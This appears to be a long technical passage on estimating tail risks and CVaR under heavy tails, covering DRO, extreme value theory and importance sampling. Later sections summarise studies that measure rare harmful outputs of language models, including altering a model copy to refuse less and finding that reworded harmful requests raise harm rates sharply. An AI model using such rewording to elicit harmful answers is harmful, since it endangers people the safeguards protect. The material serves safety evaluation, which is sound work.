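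*Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020) applies these methods to CVaR. It uses half the data to estimate the VaR and the other half for a robust average of the excess losses. This estimate is easy to compute but hard to minimize, so the method trains several candidate models by ordinary gradient steps and uses the estimate only to choose among them. Its guarantees assume a finite variance, a condition that none of the indices in the table of real harms would meet.

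A more basic problem is that extreme losses may be what the estimate is supposed to count. In the earlier example, a catastrophe has a probability of 0.0001. If the 5,000 examples are split into ten blocks of 500, the median of the block averages is zero unless at least five blocks contain a catastrophe, so median-of-means gives an expected cost of zero in more than 99.9% of samples. With 56 blocks, the typical estimate stays at zero until the sample reaches about 388,000 examples.

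An estimate of 0 for a true value of 1 is consistent with the guarantee. The standard deviation here is 100, so with 5,000 examples and 56 blocks the bound allows an error of up to 21. The bound limits large errors in either direction, and the simplest way to avoid a large overestimate of a rare harm is to estimate it as zero.

Catoni's estimator preserves more of a catastrophe's effect on the estimate. When tuned with the true σ for 99.9% confidence, it gives about 1.1 for a sample containing one catastrophe, compared with 2 for the sample mean. But it still gives 0 for a sample with no catastrophe, and most samples provide no indication that σ is 100 because every loss in them is zero.

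Truncation lowers the estimated average loss by a predictable amount. Capping the catastrophe's cost at 1,000 lowers the expected cost from 1 to 0.1. For a power law with k = 1.1, a cap at 1,000 times the smallest loss changes only 0.05% of cases but removes 46% of the mean. Mulumudi and colleagues raise the cap as the sample grows, so this bias eventually disappears. All three methods make sense when the extreme values are recording errors, but when those values are real harms, the methods discount valid evidence.

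### Infinite means

When k is 1 or less, the sample mean doesn't settle as more data comes in. It typically grows like n^(1/k − 1), so with the nuclear index of 0.55, ten times as many accidents raise the average damage about 6.6-fold. Pooling risks also fails, which is why Trout and colleagues warn that sufficiently heavy tails would make insurance unworkable. At k = 0.7, an insurer with ten times as many policies would typically lose 2.7 times as much per policy.

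If the expected cost is infinite, the CVaR is infinite too, at every α, so switching to CVaR does not solve the problem. The expected cost is the sum of α · CVaR and the contribution from losses outside the tail, and that contribution is always finite because none of those losses exceeds the VaR.

Some tail objectives can be infinite even when the average loss is finite. Chi-squared DRO depends on the standard deviation, so it is infinite when k is 2 or less. Exponential tilting is infinite for every power law, because exp(γL) grows faster than the tail probability shrinks. VaR is always finite.

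An objective cannot rank models if it is infinite for all of them. If one model causes catastrophes of every size half as often as another, it is safer, yet both have an infinite expected cost and an infinite CVaR. Chen and Wang describe stochastic dominance, an ordering that still works in this case. Under this ordering, a model is better if its chance of a loss above x is lower at every x, but two models cannot be ranked if each has the lower chance at some x.

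Real losses are limited, if only by the number of people or the amount of money in the world. Capping the loss makes the mean finite, but the result may then depend mainly on the cap. For a power law with k = 0.7 and a smallest loss of 1, a cap of one million gives a mean of 208 and a CVaR at 1% of about 19,400. A cap of one billion gives about 1,670 and 165,400. At k = 1.5, the same change leaves the mean at about 3. If an operator assigns a cost to each kind of error and the list has a highest cost, that cost is the cap.

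### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman drew the best-known conclusion from an infinite expectation, in an argument about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. He asked how much society should give up now to guarantee itself one more unit of consumption in the future. That depends on the extra unit's average worth across all possible futures. In a standard model, the unit is worth C^(−η), where C is future consumption and η measures aversion to risk, so its worth rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

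Suppose the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed with an uncertain spread. Averaging over the plausible spreads gives a Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails. If D is the fall in log consumption, an extra unit of consumption is worth an amount proportional to exp(ηD). The expected value of that amount is infinite for the same reason that it is under exponential tilting. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them removes it. Weitzman could get a finite answer only by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, and that answer grows without bound as the limit is relaxed.

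The argument also appears in the pandemic literature, where *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) treats the fitted tail of pandemic deaths, with k below 1, as consistent with the theorem.

William Nordhaus replied that the result requires two strong assumptions together, a heavy enough tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He noted that societies do not spend unlimited sums to remove tiny chances of extinction, and that they can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens. Robert Pindyck argued that if the value of consumption has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending on prevention as a heavy-tailed one.

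The infinite expected value also applies only to the first small amount saved. If society can set aside even a small amount with certainty, future consumption can't fall below that amount, and the expected value of saving one more unit is finite. An infinite value for that first amount therefore doesn't imply that society should give up everything it has.

Weitzman accepted that nobody should take the infinity literally. But he maintained that the recommended spending still depends heavily on the shape of the far tail and on the limit placed on damage, and that past observations provide little evidence about either.

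## How much more data does a tail-risk objective need?

A sample of n examples contains only about αn from the worst fraction α, so an estimate of CVaR rests on far fewer losses than an estimate of the mean. With the threshold t at the VaR, the CVaR is t plus 1/α times the average of max(0, L − t). The standard error of an average is the standard deviation (SD) of its terms divided by √n, which gives

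standard error of CVaR ≈ SD[max(0, L − t)] / (α√n).

Suppose all losses lie between 0 and B. The excess over t is zero in all but a fraction α of cases and never more than B, so its average square is at most αB² and its standard deviation is at most B√α. The standard error of the CVaR estimate is therefore at most about B/√(αn). With 10,000 examples and α = 1%, the tail contains 100 examples and this bound is 0.1B. The standard deviation of the loss is at most B/2, so the standard error of the mean is at most 0.005B. Reducing the CVaR bound to 0.005B would take 4 million examples, or 400 times as many.

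Those are worst cases, and the real difference depends on the shape of the losses. The table compares four distributions for 10,000 examples and α = 1%. The last column gives the data that CVaR needs for the same percentage error as the mean:

| Losses | Mean and its standard error | CVaR and its standard error | Data for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.5 ± 0.0029 | 0.995 ± 0.0006 | 0.01 times |
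| 1 with probability 0.5%, otherwise 0 | 0.005 ± 0.0007 | 0.5 ± 0.07 | the same |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1 ± 0.01 | 5.61 ± 0.14 | 6.3 times |
| Power law with k = 3 and smallest loss 1 | 1.5 ± 0.0087 | 6.96 ± 0.46 | 133 times |

In the first row, the worst 1% of losses all lie between 0.99 and 1, so even a few of them give an accurate average. In the second row, the CVaR is 100 times the mean and its error is 100 times the mean's error, so the percentage errors are equal. Under the power law, losses above any threshold have the same shape as the whole distribution, so averaging 100 tail losses gives about the same percentage error as estimating the mean from 100 examples. CVaR therefore needs roughly 1/α times as much data as the mean for the same percentage accuracy.

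### The error from estimating the threshold

The calculation above treats the VaR as known, but in practice it is estimated from the same sample. This usually makes little difference. For the exponential losses in the table, the true VaR is 4.61, and the estimate from a sample of 10,000 is typically off by about 0.10. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is flat at its minimum, so a threshold that is 0.10 too low changes its value by only 0.005. As with small batches, the sample CVaR is too low on average, but here only by about 0.005, compared with a standard error of 0.14.

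Other estimators lack this protection. If an evaluator takes the threshold from separate data, adds up all the losses above it and divides by αn, a threshold that is 0.10 too low raises the result by 0.48. *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* uses separate halves of the data for the threshold and the tail average, so its error bound has a term of order 1/√n for the threshold. The bound also requires that the share of losses below a given level grow neither too quickly nor too slowly near the VaR.

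Mulumudi and colleagues show how the threshold's contribution depends on how many losses fall near the VaR. Suppose the share of cases within a distance u of the VaR is proportional to u^κ. If losses are reasonably common there, κ is 1 and the contribution shrinks like 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. As losses near the VaR become scarcer, κ grows and the rate worsens towards 1/√n.

The list of 100 losses used earlier has such a gap. Treated as a distribution, it gives a loss of 50 in 1% of cases, 2 in 9% and 0.1 in 90%. With α = 1% and samples of 10,000, the VaR is 2 about half of the time and 50 otherwise, depending on whether the sample contains more than 100 losses of 50. The CVaR changes more gradually, because each loss of 50 missing from the expected 100 lowers it by only 0.48. But losses of 50 beyond the first 100 cannot raise it above 50, so it averages about 48.1 instead of the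 true 50.

The paper's own convergence rates suggest that the threshold error is not essential under heavy tails, although the paper says it is. With heavy tails, the error in the tail average shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so in large samples the threshold error never shrinks more slowly than the error in the tail average.

### Choosing among many models

Training picks the model with the lowest CVaR on the sample, so it tends to pick models whose CVaR the sample understates. A learning bound therefore has to hold for all candidate models at once. Most bounds for CVaR assume that losses have a maximum, and they differ in whether the error grows like 1/α or 1/√α.

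Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, bound the gap between sample and true CVaR for every model in a class. For losses between 0 and B, with probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(1/α) · ( 2 · complexity + B(2 + √ln(2/δ))/√n ),

where the complexity term measures how well the class can fit random noise. Soma and Yoshida study gradient descent that uses each example once, for convex losses between 0 and 1 whose slope is at most G. If the permitted parameters lie within a distance D of each other, the expected CVaR of the result exceeds the lowest possible by at most about √(G² + 1) · √(D² + 1)/(α√n). Repeated passes over the data worsen the bound by only a constant factor. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, their bound contains a term that shrinks like n^(−1/6), so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as much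 data.

The factor 1/α arises because these proofs use the steepest slope of max(0, L − t)/α, as if every example were in the tail. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) avoids this for losses between 0 and 1. There, training produces a probability distribution over models, and a complexity K measures how far this distribution is from one chosen before seeing the data. The true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR, Ĉ, by at most an amount of order √(Ĉ · K/(αn)) + K/(αn). If Ĉ is zero, only the second term remains.

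The following figures show how many examples each bound requires for an error of 0.1 at α = 1%. They set G and D to 1, ignore the complexity of the model class and use 95% confidence where the bound has a confidence level:

| Bound | What it limits | Growth as α shrinks | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Gap between sample and true CVaR | 1/α | 15 million |
| Soma and Yoshida | Average excess over the best CVaR | 1/α | 4 million |
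| Mhammedi and colleagues, with Ĉ = 0.1 | Gap between sample and true CVaR | 1/√α | 116,000 |

For comparison, 10,000 examples are enough to keep the standard error of a single fixed model at 0.1 or less. The bounds give an amount of data that is sufficient but may not be necessary. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) still has the factor 1/α in its bound. But *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) measured the gap directly over 20 repetitions and found that it shrank with more data but did not consistently grow as the tail fraction decreased.

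A small α can even reduce the data needed to choose the better model. Lee and colleagues give an example in which one model always has a loss of 0.5, while another has a loss of 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. The first model is better on both the mean and the CVaR, and its advantage is larger on the CVaR because its loss never rises above 0.5. If the second model has a loss of 1 in 55% of cases, the mean over 100 examples fails to favor the first model about 18% of the time. CVaR at 50% fails to do so in about one in a billion samples of that size.

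Their experiment with a neural network was less favorable to CVaR. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to minimize the CVaR of each batch of 100 at tail fractions from 20% to 80%. After about 40 passes over the data, these models had a higher CVaR on test images than models trained with ERM, which Lee and colleagues attribute to overtraining. Minimizing the mean of the batch's losses plus a multiple of their standard deviation did at least as well as CVaR training at its best point, and the results were more stable.

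### How many examples per parameter?

Portfolio selection shows the cost of learning more exactly, because the best answer is known. Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, consider an investor who chooses the weights of many assets to minimize CVaR on past returns. The returns are independent and follow the same normal distribution, so equal weights are best. The table gives the number of observations per asset at which the chosen portfolio's true CVaR exceeds the minimum by a given percentage:

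| Excess over the lowest CVaR | α = 30% | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 2.5% | α = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 33 | 47 | 72 | 83 |
| 10% | 14 | 17 | 24 | 35 | 40 |
| 25% | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

In the first two rows, reducing α by a factor of five, from 10% to 2%, requires about 2.5 times as much data. A normal distribution has thin tails, so its extreme losses vary relatively little. When Caccioli and colleagues simulated returns with power-law tails (k = 3), the requirement at α = 2.5% and a 5% excess was 3.7 times higher than with normal returns. Even with normal returns, 100 assets would need 7,200 daily observations, or almost 29 years of data. An investor who knew that returns were normal and estimated only their mean and variance would need about 13 observations per asset instead of 72.

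With only about two observations per asset, the optimizer finds combinations of assets that seem never to lose money. The portfolio's CVaR on past data falls to zero while its true CVaR grows without limit. This happens partly because the investor can bet unlimited amounts for and against assets. These ratios do not carry over directly to classifiers, because a classifier's losses cannot fall below zero and large networks often work well with fewer examples than parameters.

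### Other robust objectives

Some forms of DRO need much more data than CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study adversaries limited by an f-divergence in which f(r) grows like r^a for large weights r. Chi-squared DRO has a = 2, and lowering a lets the adversary give rare cases more weight. For losses between 0 and B and a fixed limit ρ on the divergence, they prove that the error with n examples shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) when a ≥ 2 and n^(−(1 − 1/a)) when a < 2, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate for every data distribution.

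Rare events explain the slower rate. An adversary with this limit can give an event of probability p a weight of about p^(−1/a), so the event adds about p^(1 − 1/a) · B to the objective. An event of probability 1/n is absent from about 37% of samples, and no method can learn its cost from those samples. Ignoring a factor that depends on ρ, the consequences are:

| Power a | Error shrinks like | Data for a tenfold smaller error | Effect of an event with probability 1 in 10,000 |
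|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times | 0.01B |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times | 0.05B |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times | 0.16B |

CVaR corresponds to the limit as a goes to infinity, which the theorems do not cover. CVaR caps the weights, which limits the effect of such an event to B/(10,000α), and its error shrinks like 1/√n when losses have a maximum. Duchi and Namkoong also show that their objectives achieve the 1/√n rate for any fixed data distribution that meets certain smoothness conditions. The slow rates apply to the hardest distribution at each sample size, which can change as n grows.

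### Learning when losses have no maximum

For unbounded losses, Mulumudi and colleagues assume only that the average of L^(1+λ) is at most some number M, where λ is between 0 and 1. For a power law with tail index k between 1 and 2, λ can be anything below k − 1. With probability 1 − δ, the CVaR of a fixed model on the sample then exceeds its true CVaR by at most

(2/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · (ln(2/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)).

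For a class of models, the logarithmic term becomes d · ln n + ln(1/δ), where d measures the complexity of the class. Without stronger assumptions, provably no method can improve on this dependence on α and n by more than logarithmic factors. The exponent of n is essentially the same as for the sample mean. Correlated data reduces the effective sample size from n to about n/ln n if the correlation fades quickly enough.

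At λ = 1 this bound is proportional to 1/(α√n), while the earlier limit for bounded losses was B/√(αn). The two are consistent because M covers all cases and says nothing about how its total divides between the tail and the rest. Let A be the average of (L − t)^(1+λ) within the tail alone. Over all cases, the excess then has an average of αA, and putting this in place of M gives an error of order

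(1/α) · (αA)^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ)) = A^(1/(1+λ)) · (αn)^(−λ/(1+λ)).

So the error depends on the number of tail examples, αn, and on the spread of losses within the tail. For bounded losses, λ is 1 and A is at most B², which gives B/√(αn) again. The full factor 1/α appears when nearly all of M comes from events much rarer than α.

### Can one observation change the choice?

Mulumudi and colleagues consider it a weakness of CVaR, but not of ERM, that one observation can reverse the choice of model. In their proof, which compares two models, the chance of such a reversal shrinks only like a power of n.

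The construction uses 10,000 examples and α = 10%. Models A and B both have zero loss in 92% of cases. In the other 8%, A has a heavy-tailed loss Z and B has a loss of Z + 1, except that B's loss is 5,000 lower than this when Z is between 10,000 and 20,000. Such values of Z are so rare that A is still better, by 0.08 in expected cost and 0.8 in CVaR.

Now suppose a sample has 800 nonzero losses, and in one of them Z is 15,000. B's total loss is then 800 − 5,000 = −4,200 relative to A's, so B looks better. If that one loss becomes zero, B's total is 799 higher than A's and A looks better:

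| | B's sample CVaR minus A's | B's sample mean minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| With the extreme observation | −4.2 | −0.42 |
| After replacing it with zero | +0.80 | +0.08 |

The sample mean changes sign along with the CVaR, so ERM makes the same mistake on the same data. The two change sign together because the proof requires at least a fraction 1 − α of the losses to be zero, which makes CVaR equal to the mean divided by α. The example therefore does not support the contrast with ERM.

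The reversal is also uncommon. If the chance that a nonzero loss exceeds z is 1/(z^1.5 · (ln z)²), which is one of the tails the proof allows, about one sample in 150,000 contains a suitable observation. The proof uses a different model B for each sample size, so it does not show that any fixed pair of models stays unstable as data accumulates.

The two objectives can differ in how much data they need when the models also differ outside the tail. Suppose model A's CVaR at 1% is lower by 1, and its lower losses outside the tail reduce its expected cost by 0.5. Its expected cost is then lower by 0.01 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.51 in total. In a sample of 10,000, one extra case on which A does worse by x adds about x/100 to the difference in CVaR but only x/10,000 to the difference in means. That case reverses the choice under CVaR if x is above 100, and under ERM only if x is above 5,100. With a tail index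 of 1.5, losses above 5,100 are about 360 times as rare as losses above 100.

ERM is more stable than CVaR when the ordinary cases favor the same model as the tail, but less stable when they nearly cancel the tail's advantage. For example, if the losses outside the tail favor B by 0.009 per case, A's lead in expected cost is only 0.001. An x of just over 10 then reverses ERM's choice, while reversing CVaR's still takes an x of more than 100.

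### Choosing α for a given dataset

The number of tail examples, αn, limits how small α can be in practice. For bounded losses, 100 tail examples keep the standard error of a fixed model's CVaR at or below a tenth of the largest loss. Getting 100 tail examples takes 1,000 labeled examples at α = 10%, 10,000 at 1% and a million at 0.01%. Training takes more data than evaluating one model, and heavy tails require even more.

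An operator may need a smaller α than the data can support. Limiting the average loss of every group that makes up at least 0.1% of cases requires α = 0.1%, and getting 100 examples in the tail then takes 100,000 labeled examples. With only 10,000, the tail would contain ten. Choosing α = 1% instead gives a more reliable estimate but a weaker guarantee for the smallest groups.

A large αn does not ensure an accurate estimate if the harm is much rarer than α. If the only loss is a catastrophe with a probability of 0.0001, a sample of 10,000 has 100 examples in its tail at α = 1%, but on average only one is a catastrophe. Changing α to 10% or 0.1% does not change the percentage error, which depends on the number of catastrophes in the sample.

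## Can targeted sampling or extrapolation make up for missing catastrophes?

The accuracy of an estimate of rare harm depends on how many catastrophes the sample contains, and an evaluator can raise that number without labeling more examples. Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, then gives each of them less weight. If case z has probability p(z) in use and q(z) in the evaluator's sample, its weight is p(z)/q(z), and

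E_p[c(Z) · ℓ(h; Z)] = E_q[ (p(Z)/q(Z)) · c(Z) · ℓ(h; Z) ].

The q terms cancel on the right-hand side, so the weighted average estimates the same expected cost as a random sample would. This holds for any q that is above zero wherever a costly error can occur.

Take the earlier system whose only loss is a catastrophe costing 10,000 with probability 0.0001. Suppose all its catastrophes come from one region, such as questions about a certain class of chemicals. The region makes up 0.5% of requests, and the system fails on 2% of them. The evaluator can afford 5,000 expert labels and takes half of them from the region, which raises the frequency of catastrophes from 0.0001 to 0.01:

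| | Random sample | Half the labels from the region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.5 | 50 |
| Weight of each | 1 | 0.01 |
| Amount each adds to the estimate | 2 | 0.02 |
| Standard error, as a share of the true expected cost | 141% | 14% |

A random sample would need 500,000 labels to reach the same accuracy. Targeting makes the estimate less accurate for cases outside the region, because they get half as many labels and a weight of 1.99. This matters little for common errors. If the system also made an error with a cost of 1 on 5% of requests, the standard error of that part of the estimate would rise from about 0.003 to 0.004.

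A developer doesn't need to be risk-averse to use importance sampling. The weights restore the true frequencies, so training on the weighted labels still minimizes an estimate of expected cost. If the developer leaves the weights out, each case in the region counts 100 times as much as it should, which changes the objective. As explained earlier, weights can lose their effect in a network that fits all its training data. Targeted labeling still helps such a network, because it supplies about 50 different catastrophes to learn from.

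The evaluator also has to know how common the region is in real use. They can find this by counting unlabeled requests, which doesn't require experts. But an error in the region's share of requests changes the cost estimate proportionally. If the region makes up 1% of requests and the evaluator assumes 0.5%, the estimated cost is half the true cost.

### When the search misses a region

Suppose only half of the catastrophes come from the region, and the other half are scattered among the remaining 99.5% of requests. The 2,500 labels from outside the region will include a catastrophe in about 12% of samples. In the other 88%, the evaluator finds about 25 catastrophes, all inside the region, and estimates an expected cost of 0.5 with an apparent standard error of 0.1, although the true value is 1. When a sample does include a catastrophe from outside the region, that catastrophe has a weight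 of 1.99 and adds about 4 to the estimate.

The method is still unbiased, but most samples give an estimate that is too low and looks precise. If the evaluator takes no labels from outside the region, every estimate leaves out half the cost, and more labels do not help.

The hard part of targeted sampling can be knowing which inputs to sample. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, point out that importance sampling requires knowing which changes to the inputs make bad outcomes more likely, and that nobody may know this for a large portfolio of complex financial contracts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Such a model produces any particular output extremely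 rarely, and no feasible search can find an input that leads to it, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Wu and Hilton therefore also tested methods that require no search. They ran small language models on random inputs, fitted a distribution to the models' internal activity, and calculated how often that distribution would produce a given rare word. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs per setting to establish the target words' probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling was the most accurate, but the methods without search also beat plain random sampling.

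*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that the second approach tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because it treats parts of the model's internal activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimators that works even when an estimate is exactly zero and can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

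### Rare outputs of language models

A language model usually generates text by random sampling, so the same request can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this for five small open-weight models, using 313 harmful requests that were not disguised to trick the model. The first column of results shows how many requests got a harmful answer when the model always chose its most probable next word. The second shows how many got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random attempts.

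| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. The second column required more than 3 million answers per model, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a copy of each model so that it refused less often, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The alteration must not be too strong, because a copy that is harmful almost every time may phrase its answers in ways the original rarely would, which makes the weights very uneven.

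The weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 weighted samples were enough to estimate harm probabilities near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. This comparison leaves out requests that got no harmful answer in 10,000 plain attempts, so the lowest estimates could not be checked directly. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and any mistakes would affect both methods.

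An accurate estimate for one request may be of little use for predicting the risk from a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of harm from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. In a test with 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

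*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) provides evidence on what happens when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. The researchers took models trained to write secure code and altered them to write insecure code more often. They did this by reversing the effect of the training and continuing in the same direction, past the point where it was fully undone. From one batch of up to about 1,000 labeled outputs, they estimated the original model's failure rate in two ways. The first reweights the failures, as above, and the second measures how fast the failure rate changes with the strength of the alteration and extrapolates back to the original model.

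Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, for failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions that can fail in only one way. Whole functions can fail in several ways, and the altered model did not always reproduce all of them. When it didn't, reweighting sometimes gave estimates that were far off, and extrapolation avoided these large errors.

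Other methods leave the model unchanged. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) approach a severe event in stages, each time keeping the worst fraction of cases and generating variations on them for the next stage. If each stage keeps a tenth, four stages reach a 1-in-10,000 event, and each stage only has to observe a 1-in-10 event.

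Eshra and colleagues tested twelve models for extremely long or repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 runs. Their prompts are artificial, so the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

Importance sampling finds more catastrophes, while extreme value theory tries to infer them from losses that are merely large. It relies on a theorem from the 1970s. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

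P(L − u > y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + y/(kσ))^(−k),

where k is the tail index and σ sets the scale. Davar and colleagues describe how to get CVaR from it:

1. Choose a threshold u that a modest share s of losses exceed, such as 10%.
2. Subtract u from each of those losses to get the excesses.
3. Fit k and σ to the excesses, for instance by matching their mean and variance.
4. For a tail fraction α smaller than s, calculate

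VaR_α = u + kσ · ((s/α)^(1/k) − 1)

CVaR_α = u + (k/(k − 1)) · (σ + VaR_α − u).

Suppose that 200 of 2,000 losses exceed a threshold of 10, and that the excesses have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 8.66. Matching this mean and standard deviation gives k = 3 and σ = 3.33. At α = 0.2%, the VaR is then 36.8 and the CVaR is 55.3. The ordinary sample estimate at this α would average only the four largest losses, while the fit uses all 200 excesses. The fit can also extrapolate beyond the data. At α = 0.01%, where a sample of 2,000 contains 0.2 cases on average, it gives a CVaR of 150.

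These results depend heavily on k. The table keeps the mean excess at 5 and changes only the tail index:

| Tail index k | CVaR at 0.2% | CVaR at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.7 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 55.3 | 150 |
| 2 | 75.7 | 321 |
| 1.5 | 109 | 758 |

A standard maximum-likelihood fit to 200 excesses with a true k of 3 has a 95% interval for k of roughly 1.9 to 6.7. The data therefore cannot rule out any of the first three rows, and the CVaR at 0.01% varies more than threefold across them.

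Lowering the threshold provides more excesses, but the curve may fit them badly because the theorem describes only the far tail. Raising it has the opposite effect. Davar and colleagues automate the choice by testing the fit at 20 thresholds, and they use the ordinary sample CVaR if no threshold gives an acceptable fit. Passing the test is weak evidence that the curve fits the far tail, where there are few or no losses to test.

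Matching the mean and variance also causes a problem for heavy-tailed harms, because every sample has a finite variance and so the fitted k for a power-law tail is always above 2. Most of the indices listed earlier for wars, epidemics and accidents are well below 2. If the true k is 1.5 and the fit gives 2, the table shows that the estimated CVaR at 0.01% is less than half the true value.

Extrapolation does not require risk aversion either, since the fitted tail can also replace the sample's tail when estimating expected cost. If the tail is fitted to match the sample's mean excess, the estimate does not change. Other fitting methods can change it.

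### Results in reinforcement learning

Davar and colleagues believe they were the first to use this estimate in reinforcement learning for general sequences of decisions. At each training step, they simulated a batch of outcomes, fitted the tail, and adjusted the decision rule to lower the fitted CVaR. In their first test, at α = 0.2%, each batch had 2,000 outcomes, with only four in the tail. Training on the fitted CVaR approached the best setting faster than training on the sample CVaR, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier. The simulated losses followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, which is the ideal case for the method.

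The second, more realistic test involved a bank that has sold a stock option and must decide how much of one component of its risk to offset with other options, which are expensive. In a million simulated price paths for each candidate setting, offsetting about 60% gave the lowest CVaR at 0.1%. With batches of 1,000 paths, which put only one path in the tail, the fitted version came much closer to the best setting than the sample version did. The gap narrowed with batches of 10,000. Neither version settled at 60%, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

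That decision rule had only one adjustable number. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended the method to neural networks and trained two on a similar hedging problem, again at α = 0.1%. They compared the networks on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 extreme ones, which they selected from the 0.1% of paths where the option pays out most:

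| Hedging loss | Trained on sample CVaR | Trained on fitted CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile, ordinary paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Mean, extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The improvement on extreme paths is large, but it lowers the overall mean loss by less than 0.01 because only one path in 1,000 is extreme. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against treating this improvement as an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the fitted version lowered the CVaR on validation data faster and more steadily, but after about 20 of the 50 passes over the data the two versions had similar CVaRs.

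### Forecasting rare behavior

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value theory to estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 requests will be when a developer has tested a model on only 1,000. For each test request, Jones, Tong and colleagues measured the probability p that the model responds with a given harmful behavior. These probabilities provide information even if no harmful response occurs during testing.

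Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest p often follows a power law in the number of requests. Suppose the highest p is typically one in a million among 100 requests and one in 1,000 among 1,000 requests. The tenfold increase in requests halves the logarithm, which means taking the square root of p. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the highest p will be about 0.03 among 10,000 requests and 0.18 among 100,000. In practice, they fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

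For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests from tests on 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a log-normal curve fitted to all the test requests. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information.

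Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to make a simpler forecast. If a fraction F of test requests had a harm probability of at most τ, they estimated the chance that at least one of n new requests would exceed τ as 1 − Fⁿ. This worked well on their reworded requests, but the random split left rewordings of almost every request in both the test and deployment sets. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any τ above the highest value in the test set, so it cannot forecast a higher harm probability than testing has already found.

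### Catastrophes with no milder version

Fitting a tail assumes that extreme losses continue the pattern of large ones. Suppose a system's ordinary losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a separate fault causes a loss of 10,000 with probability 0.0001. A sample of 5,000 misses the fault 61% of the time. When it does, a good fit to the sampled losses gives a CVaR at 0.01% of about 10, when the true value is about 10,000. No choice of threshold helps, because the ordinary losses contain no information about the fault. Working through stages of increasing severity, or searching from mild failures, can fail for the same reason. Importance sampling can work, but only if someone suspects the fault for other reasons and samples the cases where it would appear.

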